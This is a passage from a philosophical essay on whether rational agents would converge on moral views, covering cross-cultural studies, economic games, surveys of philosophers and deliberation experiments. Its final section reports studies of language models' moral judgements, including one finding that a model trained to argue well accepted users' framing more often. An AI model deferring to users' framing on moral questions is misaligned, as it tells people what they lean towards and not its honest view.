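The data were still unpublished when Fitzpatrick wrote, so this is rather thin evidence for a deep difference between two civilisations. He also points out that the students seem to have agreed on a lot. The Chinese students blamed the townspeople, which showed that they thought somebody had wronged the innocent man. Both groups apparently cared about individual liberty and peace in the community, but gave them different weight.

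The students may also have filled in missing information differently. Someone who expects the truth to come out will worry that people will stop trusting the courts, while someone who expects the secret to hold will think mainly of the lives saved. Students who agreed about how much the victims would suffer could still disagree about whether the secret would hold.

In *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, Robson (2022) defends the view that ideal agents would converge. He argues that people's answers to cases like that of the magistrate and the mob reveal cognitive defects, including partiality, that ideal agents would not have. People can be partial even if they own no property in the town, because they might identify with the rioters or the prisoner. Robson adds that we should expect cultures to disagree even if realists are right about convergence, because individuals and groups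 differ in moral development and people rely on different moral models.

The appeal to development, like Smith's old appeal to "group-think", needs a measure that doesn't depend on the answer in dispute. Knowledge of the facts or skill in reasoning might work, but someone would have to show that the groups differ in it. Otherwise an American and the Chinese students can each call the other less developed.

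### Norms that nobody has examined

Fitzpatrick's own reply is that the studies test the wrong judgements. He relies on a model of moral psychology that Stich himself developed with Chandra Sripada, in which children unconsciously pick up the norms of the people around them. When they later see someone break one of these norms, they immediately feel that the act is wrong, often without being able to say why. People can also reason slowly and deliberately about morality, but most seldom do.

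Realists who expect convergence usually expect it to come from reflective equilibrium, a method applied to people's other beliefs as well as their moral ones. The students and employers had probably never used it, so Fitzpatrick regards their answers as the starting point of moral inquiry. These studies don't show whether the differences would disappear after serious reflection.

Stich doubts that reflection would help, because people who start from different norms will probably end up with different ones, only tidier. Fitzpatrick gives several answers that a realist could try:

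- Full coherence requires much more than avoiding contradictions. Beliefs also have to support and explain one another, and few inherited moralities would pass this test without major changes.
- Moral disputes sometimes rest on other questions. Norman Daniels, following Parfit, suggested that utilitarians and followers of Rawls may disagree partly because they have different theories of what a person is.
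- Reflection can include new experiences, such as reading novels or getting to know people with other values.

Fitzpatrick doesn't claim that these answers succeed. He thinks philosophers have described reflective equilibrium too vaguely for anyone to predict where it would lead. This is enough to defend a realist against Doris and Plakias, because they claimed to have evidence against convergence. But someone who thinks agreement *makes* moral claims true needs more than a lack of evidence against convergence.

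Fitzpatrick adds that people may inherit their agreements in the same way as their disagreements. Two cultures that condemn theft may both have reasoned their way to that view, or both may have picked it up without thinking.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for such agreements. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they use game theory to tell these problems apart. Repeated prisoner's dilemmas call for reciprocity, for example, and bargaining problems call for fair division. Their theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

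- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods
- respecting what others already possess

To test this, they searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for passages about these behaviours and coded whether people regarded them as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. In the exception, from Chuuk in Micronesia, people admired someone who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies and were equally common in every region of the world. Copying is therefore a less likely explanation for this agreement than for the spread of parliaments.

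Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the study to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each value. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living, and their results were consistent with the earlier hand-coding. Word counts are cruder than hand-coding, though. They can show that writing about a society often mentions bravery, but they reveal much less about what people there think a brave man may do.

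These results support theories that connect morality with cooperation, and they count against the idea that moral codes vary without limit. But people can approve of all seven behaviours and still disagree about both of Doris and Plakias's examples. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, so the southerner who hits back shows both bravery and reciprocity. According to earlier surveys they cite, 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge.

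The coding also couldn't show how people rank the seven values when they conflict. Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn a kind of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. But the magistrate has to choose between peace in the town and courts that people can trust, and it isn't obvious which is the larger form of cooperation.

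The results also don't show who counts as a member of the group. Curry and colleagues classify favouring one's own group as cooperative. In another survey they cite, people showed at least moderate loyalty to their local community in 77 of 83 cultures, and to the wider society in 60 of 84. A society of slaveholders could approve of all seven behaviours, particularly since deference to superiors is one of them. Fair division doesn't rule this out, because Curry and colleagues allow that shares may follow bargaining power and be equal only between equals.

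### What people offer a stranger

Economic experiments can measure how much people share. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published their main results in 2001 and 2005. Average offers ranged from about 26 percent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to about 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries usually offer 40 to 50 percent. The Machiguenga accepted nearly all of the low offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people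 rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

Offers tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets, and where they gained more from working with people outside their families. A Lamalera whaling crew has to divide every whale among many people, whereas Machiguenga families do most of their work alone. This fits Gauthier's idea that fairness becomes more useful as people depend more on strangers. But with only 15 societies, it is hard to separate the effect of markets from the effects of other differences between the societies, and markets may attract people who already trust strangers.

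Curry and colleagues cite this research as evidence that equal sharing is common across cultures. It also shows that societies can share a value and still differ a lot in how they apply it. People didn't behave as purely selfish players would in any of the 15 societies, but an offer that was normal in one could be an insult in another. Offers are also imperfect evidence of moral judgement, since a selfish person will offer half if he expects people to reject less.

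### Do moral philosophers agree?

If most people have never examined their norms, disagreement among philosophers may be a better test of convergence. Leiter thinks it is the clearest challenge to realism, because philosophers know one another's arguments and have spent years thinking about them.

About 1,800 philosophers answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers. On ethical theory, 37 percent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Another question option, deontology, which starts from duties, was favoured by 32 percent, and 31 percent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could choose more than one theory. On moral realism, 62 percent were in favour and 26 percent against.

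Philosophers agreed more about some practical questions, such as capital punishment, which about 75 percent thought impermissible and 18 percent permissible. But they split almost evenly on eating meat, which about 48 percent thought permissible in ordinary circumstances and 45 percent thought wrong. Philosophers can therefore reach the same verdict without sharing a theory, though their common training doesn't guarantee that they will.

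This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who expects careful reasoning to produce a single ethical theory. It is less of a problem for Gauthier, whose bargainers need to accept the same rules but not the same theory. Some of the respondents' agreement may have little to do with argument, since most of them work in a few rich, English-speaking countries and many come from similar backgrounds.

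Parfit thought it was too soon to give up hope of convergence, because people have worked on ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, and the sciences also made slow progress before they were free of such constraints. Fitzpatrick sees little reason to think philosophers are much less biased than other people. If he is right, their disagreements are weaker evidence about ideal agents than Leiter believes, but we also lose our best available example of people who come close to the ideal.

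The vote on realism shows that experts disagree about antirealism. An antirealist who thinks there can be no truth where experts disagree would therefore have to accept that antirealism isn't true. The vote doesn't show that realism is true, though.

### Realism without convergence

McGrath (2010), in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, argues that realists don't have to predict agreement. Many realists and antirealists assume that if there are moral facts, rational and informed people would agree about them, but McGrath sees no reason to believe this. On McGrath's view, realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence. One such claim might be that people who knew all the moral truths and believed nothing false about morality would agree about it.

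A robust realist can respond this way because, on her view, slavery is wrong whether or not anyone sees that it is. Enoch (2008) makes a similar point about actual disagreement in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*. The fact that many ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we don't shows only that there is no moral truth about slavery that everybody has always accepted. He takes more seriously the argument that moral disagreement is better explained by culture than by some people's greater success at finding the truth, but he doesn't think it refutes realism.

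The robust realist still has to explain how anyone knows the moral facts. If equally informed and careful people could disagree deeply about slavery, she needs a reason to think that her own view is the true one. That is why Parfit, a robust realist himself, hoped for agreement in ideal conditions.

Smith's 1994 theory implies that there are no moral facts if rational agents fail to converge, so he could not reply, as McGrath does, that some of those agents might miss the facts. He also could not rely on the trivial claim that everyone who knows the moral truths would agree, because that agreement depends on people already knowing the truths and so can't create them.

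Someone who builds moral truth from agreement can accept that disagreement leaves some questions, such as those about honour, without a true answer, and still claim truth where ideal agents would agree, as on murder. But if the agreement has to include every possible rational agent, Street's Caligula threatens even the truth about murder. They would probably have to settle for agreement among human beings.

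Disagreement is less of a problem for Railton, and for Sterelny and Fraser, than for Smith, because they don't make moral truth depend on anybody's agreement. Fully informed people would presumably agree about what a norm does, since that is an ordinary fact about society. A northerner and a southerner could both know that the honour code now causes more deaths than it prevents, and still disagree about whether that makes it wrong to fight.

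## What evidence would refute these views?

Convergence theorists make two claims, and evidence bears on them very differently. The first is a prediction that agents of a certain kind would come to agree under certain conditions. The second is a grounding claim that what they would agree on is right *because* they would agree on it, or because of the benefits that explain their agreement. A researcher could follow the northerner and the southerner for years, learn whether they ever come to agree about fighting over an insult, and still not know whether the fighting is wrong.

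Observation can test the prediction, at least in principle, but it can't test the grounding claim directly. If everybody condemned slavery after long reflection, their agreement might make slavery wrong, or it might just be something they have in common. Historians and psychologists would record the same things in either case. To choose between the two descriptions, we need philosophical arguments, such as those about Euthyphro's gods or categorical reasons.

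A failed prediction would hurt the view more than a successful one would help it, because the view needs both the prediction and the grounding claim to be true and so can't be more likely than either. Suppose someone gives the prediction a 70 percent chance, and the grounding claim a 30 percent chance if the prediction is true. The view then has a 21 percent chance. Evidence that raised the prediction's chance to 99 percent would raise the view's only to about 30 percent, while evidence that lowered the prediction's chance to 10 percent would lower the view's to 3 percent.

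As readers pointed out in comments on an unpublished draft, *Should we expect moral convergence?*, if idealised agents disagree, a theorist who ties value to what such agents wish can fall back on relativism. Smith's original theory had no such fallback. According to the same comments, David Lewis saw that it would be better to avoid relativism but left open whether anyone could.

### What each version predicts

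| Version | Prediction | What would count against it | Has anyone looked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agents (Smith) | People with different desires come to want the same things as their knowledge and reasoning improve | Gaps that stop shrinking, or grow, as conditions improve | Only in discussions lasting hours or days |
| Self-interest (Gauthier, Arvan) | Rules get fairer where people need one another and can spot cheats, and less fair where the strong stop needing the weak | Fair rules that spread where they benefit none of the people who adopt them, or oppression that stays safe and profitable for centuries | Partly, in bargaining games, simulations and histories of reform |
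| Cooperation facts (Railton, Sterelny and Fraser) | Unconnected societies with similar problems adopt similar norms, and tend to drop norms that stop working | Norms that vary regardless of such problems, or harmful norms that last as well as useful ones | Surveys have found shared values but say little about why people hold them |

A successful prediction can even cast doubt on the grounding claim. If the strong reliably become crueller whenever cruelty benefits them, Gauthier is right about what motivates people, but many readers will conclude that self-interest can't be what makes cruelty wrong.

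Evidence that people's moral beliefs don't depend on the facts about cooperation would damage the cooperation-facts version more than disagreement would. If communities kept ruinous norms as readily as helpful ones, there might still be facts about which norms support cooperation, but Sterelny and Fraser could no longer say that people hold some moral beliefs partly because those beliefs are true.

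### "They were not yet ideal"

If two careful people keep disagreeing, a defender of ideal convergence can reply that neither is fully informed or fully rational. No one ever is, so a defender who gives this reply every time makes the prediction of convergence untestable.

*Deliberative distortions* treats deliberation as the high end of a continuum from poor discussions to an unattainable ideal, so researchers can compare better discussions with worse ones. Physicists do something similar when they reduce friction and watch what happens, even though no surface is frictionless.

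Suppose two groups start 40 points apart on a 100-point scale. An hour of balanced information brings them to 30 points apart, a day of discussion to 26, and a week to 24. Each step narrows the gap by less than the one before, and the gap seems likely to settle above 20. Anyone who had expected ideal agents to agree should then be less confident, though this wouldn't prove that they disagree.

For this to work, researchers have to say in advance what counts as an improvement. They might use scores on a test of the facts, equal speaking time, or how well people can state their opponents' arguments. They also have to judge agreement and disagreement by the same standard, so if they dismiss a disagreement because the discussion was rushed, they should also dismiss an agreement reached in a rushed discussion.

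Even a clear trend over a week may not continue through the centuries of reflection that Swinburne has in mind. And no experiment on human beings can show whether Street's Caligula is possible, so observation could never confirm Smith's 1994 claim about *all* possible rational agents.

### How much should convergence change our minds?

Suppose a woman is evenly divided between two explanations of moral change. On the convergence view, people's opinions come together because they respond to good reasons. On the rival view, opinions come together through wealth, copying and pressure to conform. She thinks convergence is 70 percent likely on the first view and 65 percent likely on the second, and then she learns that it has happened. By Bayes's theorem, her confidence in the convergence view should now be

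0.70 / (0.70 + 0.65) ≈ 0.52.

Her confidence has hardly changed, because both views led her to expect what she saw. Suppose she instead learns something about *how* people came to agree that is four times as likely if the convergence view is true as if its rival is. If she started at even odds, her confidence in the convergence view rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent. She would need about nineteen independent cases of convergence to get the same effect, and countries that copied one another's laws don't count as independent.

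With these figures, a failure to converge would lower her confidence only to 46 percent, since she never expected real people to agree reliably. Failure would lower it much more if the conditions for discussion were better. If they were so good that the convergence view made agreement 99 percent likely, while the rival view still made it 65 percent likely, then agreement would raise her confidence to 60 percent and disagreement would cut it to about 3 percent.

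This is why the debate between Huemer, Cofnas and Arvan was largely about mechanism. But evidence about mechanism also doesn't test whether agreement reached through cooperation grounds moral truth, since Arvan and an error theorist can expect the same history.

### Experiments with discussion

The simplest way to study the mechanism is to ask people for their opinions, let them talk, and ask again. PolicyEd describes an event with most of the features such a test needs. Organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of 10 to 12, which discussed policy proposals with a moderator over three days. Nobody asked the groups to reach a consensus. Researchers surveyed the participants and a control group just before the event, just after it, and a year later. The control group shows whether opinions were changing anyway, and the later survey shows whether the changes last.

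People may change their opinions in a discussion because of group influence rather than reasoning, and comparing their opinions before and after doesn't show which was the cause. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) compared three formats for a discussion in Geneva about political rights for foreigners. Some participants had to take a position at the outset, some didn't, and some had time to reflect first. Opinions changed most when people didn't have to take a position. But in that format the researchers found no sign of learning, the quality of the discussion was poor, and group influence mattered most.

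*Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (2024) is closer to the philosophers' subject. In two studies, with 3,288 and 582 participants, people judged how acceptable a controversial act was in several moral scenarios, then discussed their answers in groups of three. The groups that reached consensus often included people who held extreme views with little confidence and someone who held a moderate view confidently. These "confident grays" influenced the group's judgement most. This looks more like mediation than the discovery of a moral truth, although some people may be moderate because they have understood both sides.

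Other results are more encouraging. Gronlund, Herne and Setala put some people who wanted less immigration into groups where everyone agreed with them. Like-minded groups often become more extreme, but these participants became more tolerant. Pressure from opponents can't explain the change, since no opponents were in the room, though some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. This kind of evidence about how opinions change could sway the woman in the example.

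Some experimenters have tried to create impartiality directly. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) had groups choose a principle for distributing income before members knew what they would get, and colleagues repeated the first experiments in Poland. Most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Very few chose Rawls's principle, which gives priority to the worst off. *Decisions behind the veil* also tested Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, and found wide support both for it and for utilitarianism, with utilitarianism taking priority. These experiments show what people choose when they don't know their own position, but they don't show that reasoning would lead a person who knows her position to ignore it.

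A stronger test would compare groups with each other, because a hundred groups could each reach unanimity while half permitted an act and half forbade it. Ideal convergence requires groups to reach the same conclusions even when they start with different opinions and hear the arguments in different orders. Researchers should ask about ends as well as policies.

### Societies that developed apart

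Societies that reached their norms independently provide a longer test. The unpublished draft on moral convergence suggests looking for cases in which similar causes, acting separately in each society, led to the same views without one society influencing another. It also distinguishes two ways convergence could fail. Moral change could be path-dependent, so that a society's early conditions partly determine its eventual values, or it could be closer to a random walk, in which case those conditions won't help predict the result. A researcher could distinguish the two by checking how well a society's early values predict its later ones.

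Societies with no contact have developed some of the same practices, but not always good ones. States in both ancient Mexico and the ancient Mediterranean kept slaves. Under what the draft calls the "power convergence hypothesis", civilisations might grow alike because the values that survive are those that bring wealth, technology or large populations. A convergence theorist who treats independent agreement on fairness as evidence has to explain why independent agreement on slavery isn't evidence too. The theorist would probably answer that nobody consulted the slaves, but that answer relies on a condition about whose agreement counts.

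Truly separate societies are also becoming hard to find. Most of the cross-cultural studies describe peoples who had already met traders, missionaries or colonial officials, so it is harder to tell whether they reached a norm on their own.

### When the balance of power shifts

The theories' predictions differ most clearly when a strong group stops needing a weak one. If people keep fair rules out of self-interest, the strong group should start to break them, perhaps after a delay while old habits last. If people keep the rules because they have seen good reasons for them, the change should matter much less. At the lake, the test would come when the market village builds its fish farm and no longer needs the shrine village's cooperation.

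Moral changes made under outside pressure offer a historical test. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their essay for Forethought that many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain, and that Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing a war. The origin of these changes is weak evidence of what reflection would produce. Their persistence is better evidence, because the pressure eventually eased. But people who grew up under the new norms may keep them out of habit or because the norms serve their interests, so persistence alone isn't enough to establish which theory is right.

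Farm animals, which can't protest or strike, are a harder case for anyone who expects moral progress to be general. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and that by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. As people gained more power over animals, they treated far more of them badly. This is roughly what the self-interest version would predict, but the growing concern for animals is harder to explain on that version.

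### Agreement that may not last

All these tests study people who have limited means of pursuing their ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people may stop agreeing on useful things like health and wealth once technology lets them pursue their final ends directly. If so, even excellent evidence of agreement today would be poor evidence about the ends that fully informed people would share.

They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they went. If they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. Most people have done very little moral reflection, which may be the only reason their views are still close.

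The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. If moral reasoning were like arithmetic, more of it would correct people's errors and bring them closer together. For the case where there are no independent moral truths, Moorhouse and MacAskill support their assumption by pointing to how many questions remain open. Even two people who become classical utilitarians, and so care only about the balance of pleasure over pain, have to decide which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. They also have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how much to value a simple theory. Nothing guarantees that they will make the same choices.

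They also doubt that past convergence is a good guide to how people's values will change next. The spread of liberal values may have been a single event, and other values could easily have spread instead if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may suit industrial economies and lose their advantage when machines do the work. Or countries may have become alike because conformity made trade easier and war less likely. Each explanation fits the past about as well as growing moral insight does, and none gives us reason to expect further progress.

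This is a serious problem for Smith's kind of convergence and a smaller one for Gauthier's. In one of the essay's examples, people with ordinary moral views take the Milky Way, utilitarians take every other galaxy they can reach, and each side gets nearly everything it wants. They agree on a division without sharing a goal. But such a bargain would again depend on what each side could do to the other if they failed to agree.

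### Artificial agents as a test

Some people have suggested that AI systems could show whether reasoning leads to moral agreement. If more capable systems agreed more, without having learned the answers from humans, that would be evidence that it does.

In an informal experiment of 180 trials, language models had to advise a mining company on whether to use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour. In the first round, the weakest model clearly rejected the plan in 50 percent of its 20 trials, and the strongest model that answered did so in 80 percent. With so few trials, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. One person classified all the answers, and a more capable model refused to answer every time, so the experiment is only weak evidence.

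Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short scenes. Ratings differed between companies' models, and at almost every company the larger and more capable models were further from the average ratings of Americans. They put less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. This counts against the idea that greater capability brings models closer to ordinary opinion. It is weaker evidence against convergence among the models, because their ratings mostly shifted in the same direction.

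Other studies had different results. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' preferences become more alike as the models grow. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model with ten times as many parameters is about 21 percent closer to human preferences.

Neither agreement nor disagreement between models is strong evidence here, because their training could produce either. The models are not independent. They learn from largely the same human writing, and *Utility Engineering* suggests that this is why their preferences converge. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that 105 models tend to give the same one-word answers even to trivial prompts, where there is no truth to discover. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces this similarity to the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and finds that later training amplifies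 it. Companies also deliberately train their models to express certain values, so models will agree or disagree depending on whether their companies chose similar ones. Kirgis couldn't tell which stage of training produced the differences.

Models also give more similar reasons than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 moral questions to people and to several models. Pairs of leading models reached the same verdict 91 percent of the time, and pairs of people 88 percent. In explaining why an everyday act was wrong, two models chose principles that overlapped by 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for two people and 0.35 for a person and a model. Shared training would explain this similarity at least as well as shared moral insight.

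Capability may also be a poor substitute for ideal reasoning. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models and found that more capable models were better at resisting misleading pressure about facts, but no better at resisting it about morality. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that a model rewarded for arguing well about moral questions became more decisive and consistent, but also accepted users' framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables.

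A better experiment would start with models that learned from different traditions. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with a model trained only on English text from before 1930. The two took opposite sides on ten of twelve moral questions, including interracial marriage and hitting children. The researchers had picked contested questions and had to force GPT-5.5 to take sides, so the figure exaggerates how much the models differ in general. Still, it shows how much a model's moral opinions can depend on its training text.

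Researchers could give the same non-moral facts to language models trained on text from different periods and cultures, let the models reason and argue, and see whether their moral views converge. Such models are beginning to appear. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several with training cutoffs between 1875 and 1930, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained on classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes others trained on Polish text from before 1918.

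The Polish models are still too weak for this experiment, which is meant to find out whether reasoning can overcome prejudice. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one of them produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, which would be a suitable starting point. But the larger model, given the same phrase, counted 700,000 foreign Jews in a province where, three lines away, it put the total at 82,000. Models this weak can't reason well enough to overcome a prejudice, and using modern examples to teach them to reason could also teach them modern values.
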